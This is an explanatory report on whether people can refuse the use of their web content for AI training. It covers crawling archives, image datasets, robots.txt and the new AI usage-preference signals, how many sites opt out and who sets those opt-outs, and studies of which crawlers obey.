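# Consent and opt-out for AI training data, and whether they can be enforced

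## How data reaches a model and who can refuse

Companies that develop generative AI train their models on text and images that other people made, much of it collected from the public web, and they have seldom asked permission. Many of the people affected now object, and they have several ways to do so: signals to the programs that collect web pages, technical barriers, legal rights to refuse or to demand deletion, and methods for removing data from a model after training. Consent here means permission to use a person's work or personal data for training. An opt-out is a refusal under a rule that allows the use until somebody refuses. How much a refusal achieves depends on when it is made and who makes it, because data change form several times before reaching a model and more than one person can have a claim on the same item.

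Suppose a photographer publishes a portrait on her own website. The page's code contains a short description of the picture, including the sitter's full name. She built the site with a commercial website builder, which stores the image file on its servers.

### From web page to model

First, a crawler visits the site. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, for search, for AI training or to answer a user's question. Some AI developers run their own crawlers. Many also use Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its November 2026 release contains 2.2 billion pages. That is a sample of the web, so a personal site may not be in it. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) explains that Common Crawl ranks domains by how closely the rest of the web links to them and takes more pages from those that rank high.

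If the crawler does visit, it copies the page's code, which includes the sitter's name and the web address of the portrait. It tries to avoid image files, but the archive keeps the links to them, as a Common Crawl engineer explained in a mailing-list thread, *Get the links to all files of a certain type* (2023). A refusal made before this visit can still stop everything that follows by this route. The photographer can put the page behind a password or disallow the crawler in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists the paths crawlers are asked not to fetch. Common Crawl has a policy of obeying that file.

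Refusing is harder once a crawler has visited a page. Common Crawl describes its archive files as "append-only and immutable once written". Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation cannot edit published files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. Publishers have not always understood removal this way. The New York Times asked for its articles to be removed in July 2023 and said in November that it was pleased Common Crawl had complied. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic later found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Twenty publishers, including CNN and NBC, pressed for removal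 in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The trade body Digital Content Next sent a cease-and-desist letter in June, which Tobitt (2026) describes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. A photographer who asks Common Crawl to remove her page can expect it to be left out of future crawls, but the copy already in the files will remain.

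In a submission to the UK government, Common Crawl (2024) argued that an archive should remain free to collect public pages, and that opt-outs should bind whoever trains a model on the data. On that view, a refusal should take effect when somebody turns the archive into a training dataset.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how captioned pictures were collected from the web. Software searched Common Crawl's files for image tags with alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. It downloaded each picture from its original address and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. An existing model, CLIP, then converted each picture and its text into lists of numbers, and the software computed their cosine similarity, a measure of how well they match. It removed English pairs that scored below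 0.28. This last filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. The filters don't check who took a portrait or whether the sitter knows it was collected, so a portrait would pass if its description fits what the picture shows.

The published dataset is a table that links to the pictures but doesn't include them. The portrait's row holds the image address, the description with the sitter's name, the picture's dimensions and a few scores. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a script that downloads every picture again from the original sites. CommonPool, a successor from 2023 with 12.8 billion pairs, has the same design. The photographer therefore keeps some control over the picture for longer than over the page, because later downloads fail if she deletes the file. When Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download the pictures for a random 12.8 million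 rows in April 2025 for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), 21.4% of the links no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the site denied access. But deleting the file doesn't remove the name from the table or the copies already on other people's disks. By April 2025, CommonPool and its subsets had been downloaded 2.2 million times.

A change to robots.txt achieves less than deletion here. Hong and colleagues note that a developer of the download tool told users it does not consult a site's current robots.txt, so a refusal there does not stop the tool from fetching an image. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined the 50 largest source domains in the English part of CommonPool's smallest version. About 353,000 images came from hosts whose robots.txt names Common Crawl's crawler, and for 89% of these images the file blocks that crawler entirely.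 They suspect that the site owners decided to block the crawler after Common Crawl had copied the pages. But some of the refusals could be older than the crawl, because the files belong to the hosts of the images, and the crawler needed only the pages that link to them.

Whoever compiles a dataset can also remove entries from it. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material, and released a version without the detected links the following August. Individuals have had less success. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of the project replied that the hosting website was responsible because LAION hosted no images.

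The text on the photographer's page can enter a text dataset even if nobody downloads the portrait. Baack reviewed 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had used filtered Common Crawl data, usually a version that a third party had filtered and released. A removal request to Common Crawl does not remove the text from these third-party versions.

The next step is to train the model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training software runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. A language model is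 trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. For an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, the software adds random noise to the portrait and the model estimates that noise, using the description as a guide. Training on the portrait therefore changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and every later example changes the same weights again.

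Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. The file contains no separate copy of the portrait that anyone could delete, although a model can memorise some items closely enough to reproduce them. Erasing the developer's copy of the portrait does not change the weights. A refusal can still keep the portrait out of the next training run, but to affect the existing model, the developer would have to retrain it without the portrait or find a way to alter the weights to similar effect.

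A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can later replace the model or block certain outputs. Stable Diffusion's makers published its weights, so everyone who downloaded the file can run, modify and pass on the model, whatever the makers later agree to do. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that permission to train demands a disproportionate amount of trust, since the rights holder has to rely on developers to keep to the agreed terms indefinitely. It proposes that rights holders also give or refuse permission when a user asks the model for an output and when somebody distributes the result. The photographer might then allow training but forbid imitations of her portraits. This works only if whoever runs the model cooperates, which nobody can count on once the weights are public.

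### Whose refusal it is

So far only the photographer has refused. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject (the person the data is about), the copyright owner, the person who uploads the item and the host of the site. In the example, the photographer is author, uploader and website operator, the sitter is the data subject, and the website builder is the platform. These people can easily want different things. The photographer may want as many AI systems as possible to know her work because clients find her that way. The sitter agreed to a portrait for a website and may be appalled to find their name and face together in a dataset. Hong and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which a caption in CommonPool names a high school student at a queer event. The picture came from a news article, for which the student had supplied it.

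The sitter cannot change the site's robots.txt and normally has no copyright in the picture. Apart from any rights under data protection law, the sitter can only ask the photographer to act. The photographer is in the same position once somebody reposts the portrait on another site, because that site's operator controls its robots.txt. New signals are still for website operators, including the shared robots.txt signal that OpenAI promises to honour in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (October 2026).

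Platforms and hosting companies, rather than site operators, often decide whether a website opts out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and traced each opt-out to whoever had set it. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of the sites in each country opted out, and default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs. Where a platform turns the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have it. Where owners must turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% do, and on the website builder Squarespace only 0.19% do. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". Site owners may have opted out without knowing it, or may want to opt out but never have found the setting.

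Even a developer who wanted to ask the right person would have trouble finding them. The tables behind LAION-5B and CommonPool record the address of each image file but not the page where it appeared. That address often leads to a storage company. Among pictures from the 50 largest domains, Lee and colleagues found 27.1% on content delivery networks, which store copies of files for faster loading, and 18.6% on website hosting services. A developer cannot learn what the photographer wants from these companies' terms of service.

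### Opting in, opting out and withdrawing

Under an opt-in rule, a developer needs permission before it uses the portrait. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may use it unless the person entitled to refuse has done so. An objection is a demand that a particular organisation stop a use that never rested on the person's permission, while a withdrawal takes back permission given earlier. A sitter whom nobody asked therefore has nothing to withdraw, but once training is over, both objections and withdrawals involve the same technical task of removing the data.

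Lawyers and ethicists generally accept an agreement as valid consent only if the person knew what the use was, agreed to that specific use, could have refused without penalty, and can change their mind. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has its own version of these conditions. Silence under an opt-out rule meets them only by chance. A photographer who uploaded a portrait in 2015 could hardly have had image generators in mind. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but Hong and colleagues object that people must first know they are in the dataset and then do the work of getting out. People can also lack the freedom to refuse. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw if somebody explained the use and offered the choice. One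 interviewee thought she could only leave an online community or let developers use what she had written there. Such interviews establish that these people exist, but not how many there are. Silence doesn't prove hidden opposition either. Lawenda remarks that owners of small sites may decide against opting out because they want to appear in AI search.

The case for opt-out is practical. A developer who sent one request per second for the pairs in CommonPool would need about 400 years, and would not know where to write for a large share of them. An opt-in rule would exclude all of that material, even where the owners would not mind its use. Common Crawl adds that freely available data allow small organisations to compete with large ones. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend opt-in, arguing that many owners do not know that scraping and training take place. Developers cannot ask everyone,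 but people who were not asked have not agreed. A defender of opt-out therefore needs a further reason for putting the burden of acting on them, such as the public value of the models or the small harm to each person.

### Prevention, detection and remedy

Whichever rule applies, "enforceable" can mean three things. Prevention means the use cannot happen. A password on the photographer's page keeps out a crawler that has no login, whereas a line in robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. Detection means someone can show a breach. The photographer might find the crawler's visit in her server's log, or the sitter's name in a public table of captions. Remedy means someone can undo the breach, for instance by deleting the row or the downloaded picture.

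A person can be able to find their data in a dataset without being able to have it removed, or the reverse. People discovered that Common Crawl's archive contains Times articles because anyone can download its files, but Common Crawl gives the format of those files as its reason for not removing the articles. When a company keeps its training data secret, the subject of a portrait may have a legal right to have it deleted but no way to show that it was ever in the data.

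## Robots.txt and other machine-readable refusals

A site owner who wants to keep pages out of training data usually starts with robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the file in 1994, when some crawlers were overloading web servers, and crawler operators followed his convention for 28 years without a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published one in September 2022 as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The rules are requests, so a crawler that ignores them still receives the page.

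### How a robots.txt file works

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers. Below them stand Allow and Disallow lines, which give the beginnings of paths on the site. Suppose the photographer wants search engines to find her portraits but does not want AI companies to train on them. Her file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
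Disallow: /clients/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler not named in another group, including Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search. Both may fetch the whole site except addresses that begin with /clients/, where she keeps proofs for her customers.

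GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, ClaudeBot does so for Anthropic, and CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. The line "Disallow: /" covers the entire site because every path begins with a slash. The Allow line makes an exception for her press pictures. When several rules match an address, the longest one applies regardless of line order, so /press/ overrides / for the file /press/portrait.jpg. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule of the same length both match, the Allow rule applies.

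Google-Extended is a name in robots.txt that Google checks to decide whether some of its generative models may use the pages Googlebot fetches. It is not a crawler, and Googlebot fetches them as before.

A crawler that finds its own name in robots.txt ignores the asterisk group. Had the photographer written only "Disallow: /portraits/" for GPTBot, she would have opened /clients/ to it by accident. If a crawler requests robots.txt and gets no answer or a server error, it should treat the whole site as closed. But if the server answers "not found" or "forbidden", the crawler may treat the site as unrestricted. So when a firewall answers a request for robots.txt with "forbidden", the standard permits the crawler to fetch even the pages that the file disallows.

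### Where it falls short as a refusal

A robots.txt file covers only one host, so a blog or shop on a subdomain needs its own file. The photographer's website builder stores her pictures on its servers. If those servers have a different host name from her site, her file covers the page that displays the portrait but not the image file itself. It also does not cover copies that other people post elsewhere. The person who writes the file often has no rights in the material. For example, a shop owner may display the manufacturer's photographs, and a magazine may publish a freelancer's.

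Site owners must also know which crawlers to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish separate names for crawlers that collect training data, index pages for search, or fetch a page at a user's request, and new companies add more names. Lawenda found that among sites in five countries that block AI crawlers by name, the share naming only one company's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia.

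Blocking crawlers by name also misses any crawler that uses a different name. Lee and colleagues studied this for images in CommonPool, the dataset of links and captions. Among images whose host's robots.txt mentions GPTBot, 93% come from hosts that block it completely. Among images whose host's file has an asterisk group, only 3.9% come from hosts that block all crawlers. The program people use to download CommonPool gives none of the listed names by default, so it would be allowed by most of these files even if it consulted them.

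A new refusal does not change the status of copies a crawler has already made. Under *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), a draft for new robots.txt rules, a crawler follows the version of the file that is current when it fetches a page, though it may use a stored version for up to 24 hours. A new refusal therefore takes effect for a page only once the crawler has fetched both the changed file and the page again.

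Robots.txt also can't distinguish between uses of a page, because a Disallow rule only tells a crawler not to visit. If a company collects pages for search and for training with the same crawler, a photographer who objects only to training must accept both or refuse both. Google-Extended and OpenAI's separate crawler names let her refuse training and still allow search, but each covers only one company.

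### Separating access from use

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to find a general solution. One of its two main documents defines a vocabulary of uses that a site can allow or refuse, and the other defines how to attach those preferences to a page.

Illyes and Thomson's attachment draft adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". Allow and Disallow then govern only whether a crawler may fetch a page, while Content-Usage governs what the crawler's operator may do with the page. A server can also send the same statement with each page or picture it delivers. A Content-Usage line in robots.txt applies only to addresses that the crawler may fetch. So if the photographer blocks GPTBot from her portraits, her file contains no statement about how OpenAI may use copies it obtains from somebody else.

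*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as using an item to change the weights of a model that generates synthetic content. A face recognition system generates no such content, so refusing AI training under this definition would not keep a photographed person's face out of one. The draft defines search as an application whose main purpose is to select items and send users to them. Search results must link to the original and may show excerpts only to help users judge relevance. AI summaries do not count as search. Permission for search includes permission to train models that only the search application uses.

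A developer who reads a site's statement will find each use allowed, disallowed or unknown. Silence means unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat an unknown. When two statements conflict and nothing else settles the matter, the refusal prevails, although a contract that permits the use would normally override it. If the photographer permitted training and her website builder refused it, the refusal would prevail. The developer often couldn't tell whose preference it was following, because a line in robots.txt shows only which server it came from. Keller and Thomson also leave open whether anyone has to follow a preference at all.

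The group's members have struggled to agree. At a meeting in July 2025, the chairs saw reasonable consensus on the vocabulary, according to *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from Open Future, the advocacy organisation where Keller works. But the formal call for consensus failed. By March 2026, the editors had removed the terms for search and for AI output, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an automatically generated account of that month's meeting.

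The argument about search is partly about market power. Publishers depend on search engines for readers, and some participants feared that a search engine could make consent to training a condition of being indexed. A separate term for search would let a site refuse training while still allowing search. But search engines now build AI into their ordinary results, so the group struggled to define where search ends. The term for AI output would have covered the use of a page in a trained model's answers, and a proposal for it failed under scrutiny.

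The editors have since restored a definition of search. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has provisionally agreed on most of it and is still discussing some of the wording on training, while the dispute over AI answers continues.

Few people can use any of this yet. Version 04 of the attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026. In August, *AIPREF Content-Usage*, by the website analysis company Lumar, reported no known deployments beyond the draft authors' own demonstrations. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, introduced its own similar line, Content-Signal, in 2025, with separate settings for search, AI answers and training. An IETF draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), also proposes preferences for search and training. Any new kind of line is at a disadvantage because Google's software for reading robots.txt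 discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, 2026).

### The shared policy token

On 30 October 2026 Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a way round this handicap. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler normally stands. The photographer could add these lines:

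```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Kelley calls this name a policy token. The group refuses AI training on everything outside /press/. For the press pictures, it states a preference in favour of training, which goes further than lifting the refusal. "AI training" has the meaning that Keller and Thomson give it. Paths and longest matches work as in any other group, so existing software can read the lines. The token applies only to how content is used, and each crawler still follows its own group when deciding what to fetch.

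The asterisk group in robots.txt never applies to the token, so a site that blocks all crawlers with an asterisk has stated no preference about training. Rules that a site owner wrote for other purposes do not count as a preference either. The token lets site owners refuse training by every participating company without keeping a list of crawlers.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would honour the token, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had begun to build support for it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, Google intends to do so in early 2027, and OpenAI aims for "the coming months". Anthropic gave no date, but it was rolling out support by 10 November, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*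 (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Meta has not committed to honouring the token. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote only that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

*Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) notes that the companies handle the token differently. Google will treat it as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. The company's explanation, quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), has two consequences. First, Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini app, which means looking up web pages while a user waits and basing the answer on them. A site that refuses training with the token will also drop out of those answers unless it specifically allows Google-Extended. Second, the rule applies only if the site's file does not already mention Google-Extended. By that wording, an owner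 who has disallowed Google-Extended for a single folder and then adds the token for the whole site would still have refused Google only that folder.

Neither name covers the AI answers in Google's main search engine. In June 2026, Google began to offer a separate opt-out for these answers in its tools for site owners. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) notes that owners could not yet see how many clicks the answers bring them, so they had to decide whether to opt out without the most important figure.

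OpenAI describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training". Keller and Thomson's definition covers any change to a generative model's weights, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data). Whether OpenAI's signal will also cover fine-tuning depends on details the company has promised to publish.

Microsoft offers more choices. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists separate settings for training and grounding, plus one that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it provides to other companies. None of these settings affects a site's ordinary ranking in Bing.

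At the same time, Microsoft is retiring two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, which it has treated as limits on AI use. Site owners who rely on them must set the new preferences by 1 March 2027 to keep their restrictions. Schwartz, Rijo and Sasson give that date. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February, perhaps confusing the deadline with the day Microsoft starts to honour the new signals. Owners who don't hear of the change and act in time will lose restrictions they set years ago.

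Abu-Fadel collects several objections from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with standards, complains that the companies backed the draft before the IETF had reviewed it, and calls this "the antithesis" of the standards process. Kelley's draft has no formal standing. Anyone can submit one, and Cooper notes that the IETF receives more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year. She adds that OpenAI had contributed little to the working group. In the companies' defence, robots.txt spread for 28 years by voluntary adoption, and Google says publishers and regulators had asked for a simpler control. But Cooper expects that the token may become the standard in practice if the largest companies all support it, whatever the working group decides. Those companies may then have less reason to compromise on the points still in dispute.

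Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market, and Cooper thinks they could have offered a simple way to permit search while refusing training. At present, a photographer can let Googlebot crawl her site, but she has no shared signal for allowing links to her portraits while refusing AI summaries.

Springer also objects that, as he reads the draft, training remains permitted until a site refuses it. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary does not require this, since a site's silence means only that its preference is unknown. A company could exclude every site that has not given explicit permission. None of the four has announced that it will, so in effect training is still permitted on a site whose owner does nothing, as Springer describes.

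Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive calls the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This is the most serious gap, and the companies have not closed it in any of their replies. The photographer can keep a separate entry for CCBot in her file to stop Common Crawl's future visits, but she cannot list a scraper she has never heard of. For the token to work on second-hand data, whoever first copied a page would have to record the preference and pass it on, and the buyer would have to check it. Bannister still thinks the token is worth having as one more control.

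### Signals that travel with the work

All the signals described so far apply to a web address. Photographers and publishers have also tried to attach refusals to the work itself, or to record them where a developer could look them up. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining. In 2023 the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, added a photo metadata field that photographers can use to prohibit AI training. Content Credentials, a format from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed record of origin and editing to a file, and this record can include a statement about AI training defined by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). *AI.TXT*, an individual draft at the IETF, proposes a file for each site that would hold preferences on training, licence terms and rules for particular crawlers.

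| Signal | What it binds to | How a copy loses it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, including the policy token | Paths on one host | Somebody moves or reposts the work on another host |
| ai.txt | A whole site | As above |
| TDMRep | An address or page, through a file on the server, a header sent with the page or a tag in its code | A dataset keeps the picture's link and caption but not the page or header |
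| IPTC metadata | The image file | Software removes metadata when it uploads, resizes or converts the picture, or somebody takes a screenshot |
| Content Credentials with a CAWG statement | The image file, through a digital signature | As for IPTC metadata, unless a watermark or fingerprint leads back to a stored copy of the record |
| Opt-out registry | An identifier such as an address, an exact digital fingerprint or an approximate one | The address changes, an edited copy no longer matches, or the developer never consults the registry |

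A digital signature can show who made a statement and whether anyone has altered it, but it cannot stop somebody from deleting the whole record. A picture whose record has been deleted looks the same as one that never had a record. Each file format also needs its own embedding method. Illyes and Thomson point out that plain text has no standard place for a statement, so a novelist has fewer ways to embed one than a photographer does.

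A registry avoids both problems because the statement stays in a database, and it can also record who made the statement. Its weakness is matching works to their entries. An exact fingerprint changes when somebody crops the portrait by one pixel. An approximate fingerprint tolerates such edits but can confuse similar pictures, such as those taken by two photographers standing side by side, who may want different things. Somebody also has to know about the registry and enter the work. Lee and colleagues object to opt-out services such as Spawning's for this reason.

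Lee and colleagues searched the 4.8 million English-captioned images that they could still download from CommonPool's smallest version. They found copyright notices in the embedded metadata of 2.27%, in the captions of 0.22% and in the visible text of 0.09%. By their counts, fewer than 750 images had a notice in more than one of these places, so a developer who checked only captions would miss nine out of ten of the images with a notice. They estimate that about 122 million English-captioned images in the full dataset have one. However, a copyright notice claims ownership without refusing training, which the owner may not mind.

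Visible watermarks are more common. Lee and colleagues manually checked 955 random images from CommonPool and found watermarks on 11%. But software is poor at recognising them. One detector's score, which reflects both missed watermarks and false alarms, fell from 97 out of 100 on a standard test to 47 on the CommonPool images, largely because it mistook other text for watermarks. The older dataset LAION-5B came with a watermark score for each image, which developers could use to exclude watermarked images. On 1,308 hand-checked images, that score identified about half of the watermarked ones at the usual threshold, and two thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark.

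Websites can also refuse scraping in their terms of service. Of the images from CommonPool's 50 largest domains, 60% come from domains whose terms forbid scraping. Most of these terms do not mention AI, and they may belong to a company that stores the picture rather than the site that showed it. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the address of the page where each picture appeared, which would let developers check that page's terms, tags and robots.txt.

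### How many sites refuse, and who decides

The share of sites that refuse depends heavily on which sites a study counts. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an early audit by Longpre and colleagues, covered the web domains behind three collections of training text. According to Lawenda, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same collections. The restrictions had risen quickly during 2023 and 2024. News publishers were ahead of most others in adopting restrictions. Lawenda cites a survey by Fletcher (2024), which found that 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

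Lawenda's own count, in October 2026, also included ordinary sites. Of the 3.4 million sites it covered, 45,837 had an opt-out. Sites on a list of the world's most popular were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest, depending on the country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out, compared with 0.7% of all the German sites counted.

These counts are probably too low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's records, which rarely include sites that block Common Crawl. To measure the undercount, Lawenda drew 10,000 addresses at random from the official register of Slovak domains. Of those that responded, 4.3% opted out, against 2.9% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl, so the list missed about a third of the refusals. Any survey of opt-outs that relies on Common Crawl's data has the same bias.

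Few young software companies refuse AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator and found 18 that block at least one training crawler (3.2%) and three that block an AI search crawler. Such companies want customers to find them, so the result is weak evidence about publishers. The researchers also sell a service that measures visibility in AI answers. GPTBot appears in 98 of the files, but only 11 sites block it, so a survey that counted every mention of an AI crawler as a refusal would have been wrong most of the time.

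Those who opt out almost always use robots.txt. In each of the five countries, Cloudflare's Content-Signal line and rules that name crawlers together make up more than 93% of opt-outs. TDMRep accounts for at most 1.7%, although it was designed for this purpose. Opt-outs in terms of service are also uncommon. In Germany, counting those that appear nowhere else would add only about 5% to the total. The signals in common use are therefore mostly tied to a host.

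Many of these refusals are also a platform's choice. The clearest case is Shoptet, which hosts online shops in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Around August 2026, it began adding a line that permits search but refuses AI training to its shops' robots.txt files. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, these values were already selected. The line appears on 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops, about 1% have a line that permits everything, and the rest have none. Owners of the shops without a line may have cleared the setting, or Shoptet may never have applied it to them. Without Shoptet's line, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

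A default line in robots.txt is hard to regard as the author's own decision. A shop owner can change it but may never have seen the setting, and the photographs in the shop may belong to the manufacturers. At most, the default is the platform's guess about what its customers want. A developer might conclude that it can disregard such refusals, and Lawenda notes that their legal status is unsettled.

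A developer who ignores the refusals on Shoptet sites because the site owners did not choose them cannot consistently treat silence on Squarespace sites as consent. Squarespace owners must switch the opt-out on themselves, and hardly any do. If few owners change a setting whatever its default, then the silence of the other Squarespace sites also results from a default and cannot count as permission.

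Without reliable evidence of what authors want, it makes sense to compare the harm each wrong default would do. If Shoptet's default refusal is wrong, the work of an owner who would have welcomed training stays out of the data, and the developer loses some pages, until somebody changes the setting. If Squarespace's default permission is wrong, a developer trains on work whose owner would have refused, and changing the setting later does not remove that work from the model. This is a reason to honour a default refusal even when nobody knows whether the author agrees with it, though it is a weaker reason for someone who thinks training does authors little harm.

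Platforms could also ask site owners whether to block AI crawlers instead of guessing, as Cloudflare has done for newly added domains since July 2025. However, the owner who answers may not have made the pictures on the site.

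## Whether crawlers obey, and how sites block them

Two research teams tested which crawlers obey robots.txt by publishing their own robots.txt files and recording which crawlers came and what they fetched. The training crawlers of the largest Western developers mostly obeyed. Programs that fetch a page because a user asked for it have a worse record, and some of their operators say that robots.txt may not apply to these programs. Because robots.txt is only a request, some site owners may want to block crawlers outright, though this causes some problems for readers and archives.

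### Two controlled tests

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 40 days of logs from 36 websites at their university. The logs included 130 bots that gave a recognisable name. On one busy site, the researchers also changed robots.txt every two weeks. The original file, which left almost everything open, served as the baseline. The second imposed a 30-second wait between requests, the third closed everything except one folder, and the fourth closed the whole site. The last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot. For every bot, the researchers calculated the share of its requests that followed the rule in force. When the whole site was closed, bots could request only robots.txt itself, so a bot that read the file and left scored 100%.

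The average score was 0.62 for the wait, 0.31 for the single folder and 0.26 for the full closure. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, but the crawlers that collect AI training data scored higher for the full closure (0.77) than for the wait (0.56). GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.00 for the full closure, while Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.03. Much of the disobedience came from general scraping software and from headless browsers, which a program runs without a visible window. Both groups scored below 0.02. The score for the wait overstates obedience, since many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule existed.

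Applebot scored only 0.04 under the full closure, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. This may be because the test left almost the whole site open to Googlebot. Apple states in its documentation that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file used an asterisk to bar all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited within six months, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Applebot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading it.

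Liu and colleagues then asked AI assistants to open the pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. But ChatGPT's store also offers apps that fetch pages through other companies' crawlers. Of the 23 such crawlers the researchers found, only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it.

The two studies had matching results for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider, which is fairly good evidence of how those crawlers behaved in late 2024 and early 2025. The studies are weaker evidence about today's user-triggered fetchers, because OpenAI has since changed its policy.

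### Fetching a page at a user's request

Besides training crawlers and search crawlers, AI companies run user-triggered fetchers, which load a page while somebody waits for an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity use these names:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | None named |
| Search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
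| User's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |
| Does robots.txt govern user requests? | It may not | Yes | It may not |

In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026). Google took a similar position in March 2026 for its fetcher, Google-Agent. Both companies argue that a person requested the page, and nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt. Publishers can reply that the person may never see the page, or its advertisements, if the assistant reads it for them.

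The separate crawler names help a site owner who objects only to training if the companies keep the purposes apart. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes when a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. It also says it does not train directly on pages its assistant fetches. Liu and colleagues point out that the text could still get into a model if the company trains on users' conversations. Site owners have no way to check whether this happens.

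TollBit's figures for Europe in the first half of 2026 cover these user-triggered fetchers. PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified reached addresses that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. TollBit sells licensed access to publishers' pages and a paywall for bots, so it benefits when robots.txt looks weak.

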